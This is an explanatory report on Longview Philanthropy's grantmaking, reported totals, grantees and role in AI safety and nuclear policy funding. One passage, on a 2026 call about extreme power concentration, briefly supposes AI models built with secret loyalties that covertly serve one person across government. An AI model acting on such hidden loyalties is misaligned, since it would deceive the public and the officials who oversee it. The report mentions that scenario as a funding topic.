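# Longview Philanthropy's track record and influence on AI safety and governance funding

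## What is Longview Philanthropy, and how much money has it directed?

Longview Philanthropy is a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors on their giving and makes grants of its own. It aims to reduce global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. It has offices in London, Washington and San Francisco, and it now focuses on two programs, one on AI safety and governance and one on nuclear weapons policy. By its own count, it had directed about $170 million to other organizations by the end of 2025.

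### People and structure

Simran Dhaliwal, a former research analyst at Goldman Sachs, is the chief executive. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists Cargill as founder, outside the current leadership team. Katie Hearsum is president and oversees operations, and Michael Aird leads the AI grantmaking. Carl Robichaud leads the nuclear program. He previously spent more than a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large American foundation. The nuclear program dates from December 2021, according to *Longview Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Longview still names biosecurity among its grantmaking areas but has no separate team for it.

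Most of the AI team's growth came after early 2025, when it had two members, Aidan O'Gara and Zach Freitas-Groff, according to Longview Philanthropy on the same forum. That November, Longview Philanthropy (2025) expected to have six AI grantmakers and four nuclear grantmakers at the start of 2026. The current staff list has ten names under AI. *People Operations Associate* (2026), a job advertisement, gives a total of 23 full-time staff as of April 2026. Longview planned to pass 35 by the end of the year, according to another advertisement from that spring, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*.

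Longview's legal form has changed, which matters for anyone looking for its accounts. It was once part of the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that also housed the careers organization 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Longview Philanthropy*, an outdated notice on its job board, still lists Longview as part of the foundation. Longview then operated through two legal entities of its own, one British and one American. An older version of its legal page, Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure*, describes them as separate and independent, each with its own board. The current version, Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, describes the American entity, a public charity, as the parent of the British company.

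### How a donor's money reaches a grantee

Longview built its free service mainly for people who give more than $1 million a year. These donors get tailored teaching about the risks, grant recommendations, and reports on what their grants achieved, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. In 2025 Longview added a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and are already convinced of the case for it.

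A donor who likes a recommendation can pay the grantee directly, for instance from their own foundation or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor proposes grants. Alternatively, the donor can pay into a pooled fund, which combines many donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants, and Longview then pays the grantee. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025) lists judging when to draw on a fund and when to take a grant to individual donors among the grantmakers' duties.

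Longview had four pooled funds at the start of 2026, all listed in Longview Philanthropy's *Head of Development Operations* (2025). Anyone could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview offered the other three mainly to donors of more than $100,000: the Frontier AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Digital Sentience Fund, which concerns the possible wellbeing of AI systems. The Frontier AI Fund began work in December 2024 and supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview discloses what each organization received in a report it shares with donors and with prospective donors of more than $100,000. It keeps such reports private so that it can use these funds for riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. That is a reasonable motive, particularly in policy work, but it means outsiders cannot judge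 the grants.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how the organization investigates grants. Staff compile a longlist of projects from their own research and from outside experts, then pick the most promising. They first ask what each grant's biggest effects would be, how competent the key people are, how cost-effective it looks, what might make it fail, what harm it could do, and what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. They then resolve any remaining questions, settle the budget and write down concrete predictions. Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members regard it as exceptional.

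The donor then receives a written report, which includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions. Staff check the grantee's governance and legal registration before the grant is paid. Afterwards, they hold regular check-ins and routinely ask whether they would make the same grant again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

On paper this is a careful procedure, and writing down predictions in advance is more than many funders do. The bar of two votes is harder to interpret, because when the AI team had two grantmakers, it could mean that both of them liked the project. Not every grant goes through the full procedure. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) allows for "very brief and rapid investigations" where a case warrants them. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity, looked at some of Longview's grants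 and generally saw the process working as intended.

The investigation's most important question for judging Longview itself is what would happen otherwise. The counterfactual effect of a grant or piece of advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A grant is fungible if another funder would probably have made it. For example, a $1 million grant to a laboratory that was about to get the same $1 million elsewhere leaves the laboratory's funding unchanged and lets the other funder spend its $1 million on its next-best project, which may be nearly as good or much worse.

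### The Emerging Challenges Fund, 2022–2026

For four years, Longview also offered a public fund for people who are not rich. It launched the fund with Giving What We Can in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, named after the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in decisions today. The fund later became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview recommended the grants, with input from Giving What We Can's researchers. Giving What We Can published the grant reports at first. Longview later took over publishing them, a change that Giving What We Can told donors was immaterial to the grantmaking itself.

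The fund was meant to support work that was effective and "legible", meaning an ordinary donor could understand its merits without confidential briefings. In 2025 it raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Some funded policy work, including talent pipelines into government and discussions between the United States and China about AI and arms control. Others paid for research, including on whether AI systems could speed up biological misuse.

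In November 2025, Longview was still inviting people to join its Emerging Challenges Fund and said it would spend new donations on organizations it investigated in 2026. It later closed the fund. The closure notice, in Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for donations already on their way to count toward a final round of grants. By then, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million.

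Longview said it closed the fund because a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well, and its own comparative advantage is in advising major donors. The amounts support this explanation, since four years of the fund's grants come to about 2% of what Longview says it directed between 2018 and 2025, and a single large donor could match them with one gift. Longview referred its small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. The closure is also a loss for outsiders, because it ends a series of public grant reports.

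### The reported sums

Longview's main measure is money directed, which is the total of gifts donors made on its recommendation and grants from the funds it manages. It has published this figure mostly in job advertisements and forum posts, with different cut-off dates and wording. The table lists these statements in date order, along with the sums for individual funds.

| Date of statement | Sum | What it counts | Source |
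|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8.6 million | Money raised by the Frontier AI Fund since late 2024 | Longview Philanthropy, forum post |
| June 2025 | About $9 million | The same, a few months later | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| June 2025 | Over $120 million | Money "directly influenced or moved" since the founding | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| After September 2025 | No sum given | 18 organizations supported by the Frontier AI Fund in nine months | Longview Philanthropy, fund page |
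| November 2025 | Over $50 million | Money directed in 2025 so far, to more than 50 projects | Longview Philanthropy, forum post |
| Around the end of 2025 | Over $60 million | Forecast for the whole of 2025 | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| April 2026 | Over $60 million | Money deployed in 2025 to AI safety alone | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| April 2026 | Over $166 million | Money "advised on or directly deployed" over seven years | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
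| Spring 2026 | About $100 million | Money directed from 2018 to 2024 | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Spring 2026 | Over $70 million | Money advised on in 2025 | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Spring 2026 | About $200 million | Aim for 2026 | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| 2026 | Over $3.5 million | Grants from the Emerging Challenges Fund since August 2022 | Longview Philanthropy, closure notice |

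The figures of over $50 million and over $60 million for 2025 differ because they come from different points in the year. The lower one appeared in an appeal for donations, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), which drew its first comment on 19 November, so at least six weeks of giving remained. The higher one was a full-year forecast in an advertisement that closed on 25 January 2026 and described Longview as "on track" to reach it. By spring, the figure for the year had risen to over $70 million. The April figure of over $60 million covers only AI safety. If both spring figures are right, roughly $10 million went to nuclear policy and everything else in 2025.

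Longview also says it directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. That would put its 2024 total below $35 million and leave at least about $65 million for the six years before that. So Longview directed about as much in 2025 as in its first six years combined, and any judgment of its record based on grants from before 2024 concerns a much smaller operation.

Longview's cumulative totals are roughly consistent. About $100 million to the end of 2024 plus over $70 million in 2025 makes about $170 million, and rounding could explain the difference from the $166 million in the other spring advertisement. The $120 million figure from June 2025 also fits if Longview directed about $20 million in the first half of that year. But Longview Philanthropy's *Grants and Compliance Manager/Associate* still used the $120 million figure around the end of 2025, when Longview's other statements implied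 at least $150 million. Job advertisements can be out of date, so a single total taken from one can easily be off by tens of millions of dollars.

Around the turn of the year, Longview expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. By April it was aiming for about $200 million, which it thought would make it the second-largest funder of AI safety. It also expected to be the largest grantmaker in nuclear weapons policy. The higher target suggests that Longview was expecting large new commitments, though it might equally reflect optimism.

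### What the filings can confirm

American charities list the grants they pay in an annual tax return, Form 990. For Longview's American entity, the 2024 total is small. Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile on a commercial site that digests charity data, puts it at $455,100 to five grantees, with nearly half, $219,000, going to the research organization Rethink Priorities. Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, from a similar site, gives the same $219,000 and also lists $18,843 to the AI Objectives Institute. These amounts are consistent, since subtracting them and the other two grants Impala names from the total leaves about $50,000 for the fifth, close to the $51,000 median in Impala's profile. Both sites are secondhand sources, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact dollar amounts.

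The $455,000 and the tens of millions that Longview says it directed in 2024 measure different things, so the gap between them does not prove exaggeration. If a donor reads a Longview report and sends $5 million from a family foundation to a research institute, Longview adds $5 million to its total, but its own tax return does not change. The foundation reports the payment on its return and need not show who recommended it. If the donor uses a donor-advised fund, the recommendation is even harder to trace, because the charity that hosts the account reports the grant as its own.

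Timing and Longview's legal structure widen the gap. The American entity has been tax-exempt only since February 2024, and the Frontier AI Fund began work that December, so the 2024 return could have included almost none of the fund's grants. The British company also pays grants, which would not be reported as grants by the American charity. In earlier years Longview was part of Effective Ventures, so any grants it paid then should appear in Effective Ventures' accounts.

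Revenue is also a poor check on how much money Longview has directed. *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a listing of tax data, shows the American entity with $10.0 million in annual revenue and $6.8 million in assets. That revenue can include gifts toward Longview's own costs, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, has helped to pay.

The pooled funds give a rough idea of how much money went by each route. By June 2025 the Frontier AI Fund had raised about $9 million, and the Emerging Challenges Fund cannot have granted more than about $3.5 million. Those amounts total about a tenth of the $120 million Longview then reported. Including the nuclear fund would raise that share, but most of the money very probably went directly from donors to grantees, so it would not appear in Longview's filings.

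Outsiders have to take most of the total on trust, because the published totals come without a list of gifts or donors, or a rule for what counts. "Influenced" is a looser word than "moved", and a gift from a donor who took advice from three organizations could be counted in full by all three. The service for donors of more than $100,000 is for people who already want to give to AI safety. Some of their money would have gone to the field anyway, and with that money Longview could change only which project received it, or when. The total for money directed would be the same whether the advice changed all of those choices or none.

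The American charity's 2025 tax return should make it easier to check one part of the record, because it is the first to cover a full year of the Frontier AI Fund. Like earlier returns, it will omit gifts that donors made directly to recipients.

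## Which organizations and fields has it helped start or sustain?

Most of the grantees Longview has publicly named already existed and had other funders. Longview has a stronger claim to have helped start fields than organizations. In 2025 and 2026 it invited proposals on three AI topics that few people were working on, and it co-founded a consortium that funds work on nuclear risk.

The public cases are a small sample. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which published its grants, paid out more than $3.5 million in four years. The private Frontier AI Fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations in its first nine months, an average of about $617,000 each, according to an earlier version of Longview Philanthropy's page on the fund.

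### Grants to existing organizations

The table lists the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants from its first three years. Its sources are Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) and *Longtermism Fund* (2023), and a later summary by Longview Philanthropy. Other donors advised by Longview also funded some of the projects.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $70,000 | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure |
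| 2022 | SecureBio | $60,000 | Scientists, an air-cleaning trial and a policy unit |
| 2022 | Rethink Priorities | $30,000 | Research on existential risks |
| 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Nuclear policy work and fellowships |
| 2023 | METR | $220,000 | Staff to test AI models for dangerous abilities |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 | Computing and students for research on how AI models work |
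| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Research on vulnerabilities in superhuman AI |
| 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | A workshop on discouraging state biological weapons programs |
| 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | A director of research and administration |
| 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Workshops on how conflicts could escalate to nuclear war |
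| 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | A plan for far-UVC, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air |
| 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Work on bias in nuclear decisions |
| 2024 | Six European civil society organizations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promotion of non-nuclear deterrence |
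| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial dialogues between the United States and China |

These grants total about $2.2 million. The six grants made in 2025 presumably account for most of the other $1.3 million. As of 21 November 2026, Longview Philanthropy had not published the final grant report it planned for that year.

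Longview helped METR grow, as one of several supporters. In 2023, METR was still a project of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, but it had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release. It needed millions of dollars over the following 18 months, so Longview's $220,000 could cover only a small part of its plans.

Some of the smaller grants covered costs that other funders did not. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, a group of epidemiologists, got most of its money from the US government and large foundations, which generally paid only for research. Longview's $80,000 helped pay the salary of the person who ran the center's research and administration. The grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative paid for what Longview judged was probably the best of the organization's unfunded projects.

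Longview has published a one-line result for each of its 2023 grants and refers readers to its annual report for more. Some of these results are easier to believe than others. Longview reported that the Carnegie Endowment's project had shown the risks of escalation to be highly uncertain, a modest finding that a few workshops could plausibly produce. It also reported that its grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", a treaty among most of the world's countries. "Shaped" is a strong word for a grant that paid for one expert workshop, a list of recommendations and some staff time, although the workshop may well have fed into the treaty talks.

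### The EU AI Act grants

The largest item in the table, $733,000 for six nonprofits to help draft the EU's Code of Practice, is also the clearest example of what Longview wanted the fund to do. The code explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU invited civil society organizations to help draft it in 2024, but taking part requires staff time that small nonprofits often cannot spare at short notice. Longview's funding averaged about $122,000 per organization and made up 57% of the fund's grants for the year.

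Longview Philanthropy gave three reasons for using the public fund. Ordinary donors could easily see the value of expert advice on how to carry out the law. The groups needed money from varied sources so that nobody could dismiss them as the voice of a single interest. The fund could also pay quickly.

American tax data confirm part of this. Kindora lists three grants whose stated purpose was to strengthen best practices for AI governance in Europe. They went to Rethink Priorities, the Players Philanthropy Fund and the AI Objectives Institute, and total about $289,000, roughly two-fifths of the $733,000. All three recipients have American addresses, so at least some probably passed the money on to European groups. The rest may have come from Longview's British company or a partner charity.

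The European Commission published the finished code in July 2025. There is decent evidence that the grants paid for participation in an important process, but it is harder to establish what the six groups contributed. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy reported that the fund's grantees had worked to shape the governance of advanced AI in Europe, but it did not identify a passage of the code that they had added, changed or defended. Many others took part in the drafting, including AI companies, so even a passage that matched a grantee's proposal might have had several authors.

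### Has Longview started any organizations?

Longview Philanthropy tries to help start new organizations and teams. Its Frontier AI Fund can give new organizations their first funding. The duties in its 2026 advertisement for grantmakers in American AI policy include recruiting founders and encouraging existing organizations to start new teams. Giving What We Can has also told donors that the Emerging Challenges Fund sometimes supports groups that Longview seeded or helped to form.

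None of these statements includes a named example, and the 2022 and 2023 grant reports don't describe Longview as any recipient's first funder. Longview may have been the first funder of some of the 18 organizations in the Frontier AI Fund's private report.

Kindora's tax data, which are incomplete, list 15 of Longview's more recent grants, including general support for the Horizon Institute, METR, the Foundation for Secure AI and the RAND Corporation. Two others paid for training early-career AI safety researchers at MATS and Neuromatch. Kindora dates these grants to 2026, but they probably belong to 2025, because it also dates the Pacific Forum and AI Act grants to 2025, a year later than Longview's own summary does. The amounts are unconfirmed, so the list is more reliable for who received grants than for how much they received.

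Judging by the grantees listed, Longview appears to have mostly helped sustain organizations rather than start them. RAND dates from the 1940s, and the MATS grant was to expand an existing program. Horizon and METR had both received money from the Emerging Challenges Fund in earlier years, which suggests Longview keeps funding grantees it likes. The list does not separate the Frontier AI Fund's grants from Longview's other grants.

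### Calls for proposals in new fields

Longview is more distinctive as an organizer. A request for proposals, a public call in which a funder names the work it wants and invites applications, can draw people into a subject that has few organizations to fund. By November 2025, Longview claimed to have helped "catalyze" two such fields, hardware-enabled mechanisms and digital sentience.

Longview planned to award between $2 million and $10 million for technical work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, with a deadline of 6 June 2025, according to its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. These mechanisms are changes to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that make it easier to verify how people use the chips. For example, they could help the American government enforce its limits on chip exports, or let the United States and China check that both were keeping to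 a treaty on AI.

One priority was a way to check where a chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close, and timings from several servers narrow down its position. Longview wanted a prototype that was accurate to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometers and could withstand attempts to fake the location. Another priority was a device that limits how fast data can leave a machine, to protect AI models from theft. A leading model's files run to hundreds of gigabytes, and at a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes.

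The most ambitious idea was a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that could enforce many rules on a chip. Longview considered seeding a new research organization to produce a working version within two to three years. It put the possible first grant at $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the budget for the whole call, so this project could have used all the money.

Longview intended such devices for actors who want to cheat but are afraid of getting caught, since a good chance of detection may be enough to deter them. It thought ordinary companies could be checked without special hardware, and that a hostile state willing to break the rules openly would probably defeat the devices.

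The field of hardware-enabled mechanisms already existed when Longview Philanthropy called for proposals. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* cited technical designs from 2023 and 2024 and an early prototype for verifying location. Longview offered millions of dollars to turn designs into devices and then try to break them. The call's page lists no awards, so it is unclear how much of the money Longview awarded or whether any device works. Longview has remained interested in the field. Its current staff list includes one grantmaker who leads technical AI governance, including verification of how people use chips, and another who specializes in that verification.

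The digital sentience call concerned whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview ran it with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, and closed it on 9 July 2025. The funders offered to pay for new organizations, new programs at existing ones and academic work, and they offered some new organizations free help with operations. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, they regarded the small number of people in the field as its main bottleneck. They wanted research on which features go along with sentience and on what might make an AI system's experiences good or bad. They also wanted work on how political systems could respond if people came to believe that AI systems had interests.

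Longview's Digital Sentience Fund supports the same kind of work. Its manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, has said he aims to make the long-term future go well if humanity avoids an AI takeover, through work related to the wellbeing of AI systems. Some people in the field doubt that the fund's broader grants serve that goal. The fund may also have lacked money, since a Longview notice copied by Granted AI, a grant-search site, described projects from the 2025 call that staff had vetted but not yet funded.

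Longview followed up in 2026 with a larger call, this time under the name "digital minds". It expected grants to typically range from $50,000 to $2 million. It also offered research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years, and shorter fellowships for people changing careers. Applications closed on 24 July.

The field of digital sentience had grown by 2026. In its call that year, Longview Philanthropy pointed to several mentorship programs that had begun supporting work in the field in the past year, including the Cambridge Digital Minds Fellowship and Neuromatch's AI Sentience Scholars. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also hired people to work on these questions. This growth followed Longview's first call, but the companies had their own reasons to hire, and Longview did not say in the 2026 call which of the new programs it had funded. Longview still has a stronger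 case for having helped build this field than any other, because the field was tiny, only three funders backed the 2025 call, and the funding on offer could be used to start new organizations.

Another call from 2026 dealt with extreme concentration of power, the possibility that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and judges, who can refuse to cooperate, and that protection weakens if AI systems do most of those jobs. Developers might also build models with secret loyalties, so that a system used widely across government serves one person. Longview asked for work in twelve areas, including ways to detect such loyalties, oversight of government AI, and AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

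Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, plus career funding usually lasting about three months. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, and its page lists no awards or partner funders. The call is evidence of what Longview wants to fund, but it is too early to look for results.

### Nuclear weapons policy

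Longview entered nuclear policy as the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's main funders, was leaving. MacArthur had supported work on nuclear risk for more than 40 years, and gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, or about $17 million a year. At the end of 2020, it decided to stop after a final $30 million round, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* gives the end of 2023 as the planned exit date.

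MacArthur was winding down several large programs at about the same time, and grantees thought the nuclear field suffered most, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. The closing grants helped somewhat. An evaluation for the foundation found that many of the field's core organizations had made progress on their finances, but judged that the program had ended at a sensitive moment. Longview estimated in its summary of the 2024 grants that philanthropic funding for nuclear policy had halved, to less than $40 million a year.

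Longview's nuclear weapons policy program dates from December 2021, and Open Philanthropy contributed $500,000 over two years to support Carl Robichaud's grantmaking there. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the program's pooled fund now supports research that produces proposals ready for use when a political opening comes, training for people who may later work in government, and unofficial talks between rival powers, which can continue when diplomats are not speaking to each other. The $50,000 grant to Pacific Forum, for example, was for talks between the United States and China.

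Longview did not create the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, but has backed its work at least three times. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave the council $15,000 in 2022 and $210,000 in 2024. In January 2026, Longview, the Carnegie Corporation and others together gave it $487,000 for talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space.

That last award came from the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, the clearest case of something Longview helped create. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, Robichaud's former employer, organized the consortium and announced it in April 2025 with up to $10.2 million for two years. Carnegie committed up to $4 million of this, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor were to provide the other $6.2 million.

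The consortium's members share applications but do not pool their money. All of them assess each proposal in the first stage, and outside experts help review those that advance. Each funder then decides which projects to support and signs its own grant agreement. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited requests of $50,000 to $750,000, which opened the competition to smaller projects than earlier reporting had suggested. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) had reported a likely minimum of $500,000.

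The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and awarded them $5.44 million, with nine of the awards below $500,000. Longview helped fund ten of the twelve, more than any other named member, and Carnegie Corporation of New York supported eight, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The announcement gives only a total for each project, not the amount Longview contributed. Four of Longview's ten projects had no Carnegie funding, so in those cases at least, Longview was not just backing Carnegie's choices. Those four received about $1.2 million from Longview, PAX sapiens and other funders for work on topics such as Chinese relations with the West and nuclear escalation in orbit.

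The Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden has since joined the consortium, which held a second call in May 2026. The first-round projects are too recent to have produced many results.

Longview is probably a more important funder in nuclear policy than in AI, although it directs far more money to AI. Its published totals for 2025 imply that roughly $10 million went to causes outside AI, including nuclear policy. If most of that went to nuclear work, Longview provided up to about a quarter of the field's $40 million in annual funding. This is a rough estimate because it combines Longview's own figures from different years. Few other funders in the field are of similar size. Founders Pledge, for instance, reported $10.8 million in contributions to its program in 2025, but that program covers global catastrophic risks in general. In AI, Longview would be only the second-largest funder even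 if it met its ambitious target for 2026.

Even where Longview provides a large share of a small field's funding, many promising proposals go unfunded. In the consortium's first round, Longview counted more than $68 million in promising proposals, and the awards covered about 8% of that.

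## Has it made AI safety less dependent on Open Philanthropy?

Longview has made AI safety somewhat less dependent on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but it is still much smaller. In 2025 Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety, about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed. Open Philanthropy also agreed to pay about $20 million toward Longview's running costs. Longview's money matters most to groups that cannot, or would rather not, get most of their income from one source.

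### Why reliance on one funder is a problem

A funder that changes its priorities can put many organizations in trouble at once, as happened in nuclear policy when the MacArthur Foundation left. AI safety faces a similar risk because most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. The wider effective altruism movement has already lost one major backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. A nonprofit director told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that the movement's members have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

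A dominant funder can also hold a field back by being slow. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding of such work for a year or two. He added that the organization had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund, so staffing was not the only constraint.

Open Philanthropy made its own case for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), shortly before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It admitted that it had been slow to see how much advances in AI were raising the value of technical safety research. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had paid for some of this work in the meantime. It also said that Good Ventures turns down some projects that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding, and gave the example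 of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures.

The worry that grantees avoid disagreeing with their main funder is harder to document, because people who hold back rarely say so, and the evidence is indirect. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted only a minority of their income to come from any single source, though they may have wanted this as much to guard against sudden cuts as to protect their freedom to disagree. In policy work, a group's credibility also depends partly on who funds it. Groups working on European policy benefit from having European funders, and right-of-center groups benefit from having right-of-center funders.

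These limits make outside money more valuable. Suppose a think tank will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere, so it can accept $1 million from Good Ventures. If a Longview donor then gives $500,000, the think tank can accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy said it could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It made this estimate while trying to attract donors and did not show a calculation. However, the think tank in this example grows but still gets half its money from Good Ventures.

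### How the funders compare

Longview's growth has been modest compared with Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The table compares these sums with those of other funders. The figures for the last four come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

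| Funder | AI safety funding in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview | Over $60 million | About $200 million, including nuclear work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

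In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about twice what Longview had directed in total by the end of 2025. One of Coefficient's 2026 grants gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

The bulletin's forecast for Longview in 2026 is much higher, at $350 million. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the bulletin doubled the difference to cover a full year. But Longview's other statements imply a total of about $170 million at the end of 2025, so the $89 million was probably out of date or counted something narrower. Starting from $170 million, the six-month rise is $96 million, and doubling it gives $192 million, close to Longview's own target.

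By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient provided $400 million in 2025, about 72% of the money from all the listed funders. If Longview reaches $200 million in 2026, Coefficient's share falls to about 61%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Without it, Coefficient's share would still be about 72%, because Longview and the other funders together are growing only about as fast as Coefficient. These shares are rough, since some money passes from one listed funder to another and is counted twice.

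They also depend on what counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropic funding for climate work in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times that for AI safety in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The $168 million may leave out some of its policy grants, so the true share was probably higher.

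Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years tracing the money behind groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. In her October 2026 map of the funding, she attributes about 71% of $2.9 billion to Coefficient. That is about $2.1 billion, far more than Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2024 or 2025, so the map must combine several years of funding. A cumulative share changes slowly and gives little weight to funders that have only recently grown, such as Longview. Public records also show Coefficient's payments to Longview but rarely link Longview to the gifts it recommends. A map based on such records would therefore tend to show Longview as a recipient of Coefficient's money and miss most of the money Longview directs.

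Concentrated funding is also a political liability. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). She had by then traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors that included Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. A broader set of funders would make that charge harder to sustain if they were visibly separate from Coefficient.

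### Is Longview itself independent?

Longview is only partly independent of Open Philanthropy financially. Open Philanthropy lists ten entries for Longview, worth $22.3 million in total. Two, together worth just under $20 million, are general support for operating costs. The rest include $770,076 for AI policy work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $595,426 for teaching the public and philanthropists about effective giving.

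Older versions of these pages show smaller sums because Open Philanthropy updated them as it added money. The first operating entry appears to have begun as *Longview Philanthropy general support 2023*, a single grant of £900,000, or about $1.1 million. It grew to three grants worth $3.3 million and, by August 2024, to four worth $4.0 million. The second entry, from October 2024, rose from $15.2 million to $16.0 million. Adding every version together would give almost $40 million, about double the actual total.

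The October 2024 grant was large for an organization of Longview's size. Longview had 23 full-time staff in April 2026. Assuming each costs $250,000 a year, the total would be about $5.8 million a year, and the grant would cover nearly three years. Several private donors have also contributed to Longview's costs, so it might survive losing Coefficient's support, but it would probably have to make cuts or urgently look for money.

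Coefficient has paid for salaries at Longview, but nothing public suggests that it has a say in Longview's recommendations. Open Philanthropy described Longview as advising donors independently and welcomed that. It had a good reason to fund an independent adviser, since it wanted other donors to correct its blind spots. Still, Longview has some reason to avoid a public quarrel with Coefficient, which is both its largest known backer and the field's largest funder.

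It is less clear whether Longview's donors bring new money. Longview attributes part of its growth in 2025 to donors who already accepted that the risks were real and wanted help to give better, faster or more. Only the last of these clearly adds money to the field, although giving faster can be valuable if the next few years matter most.

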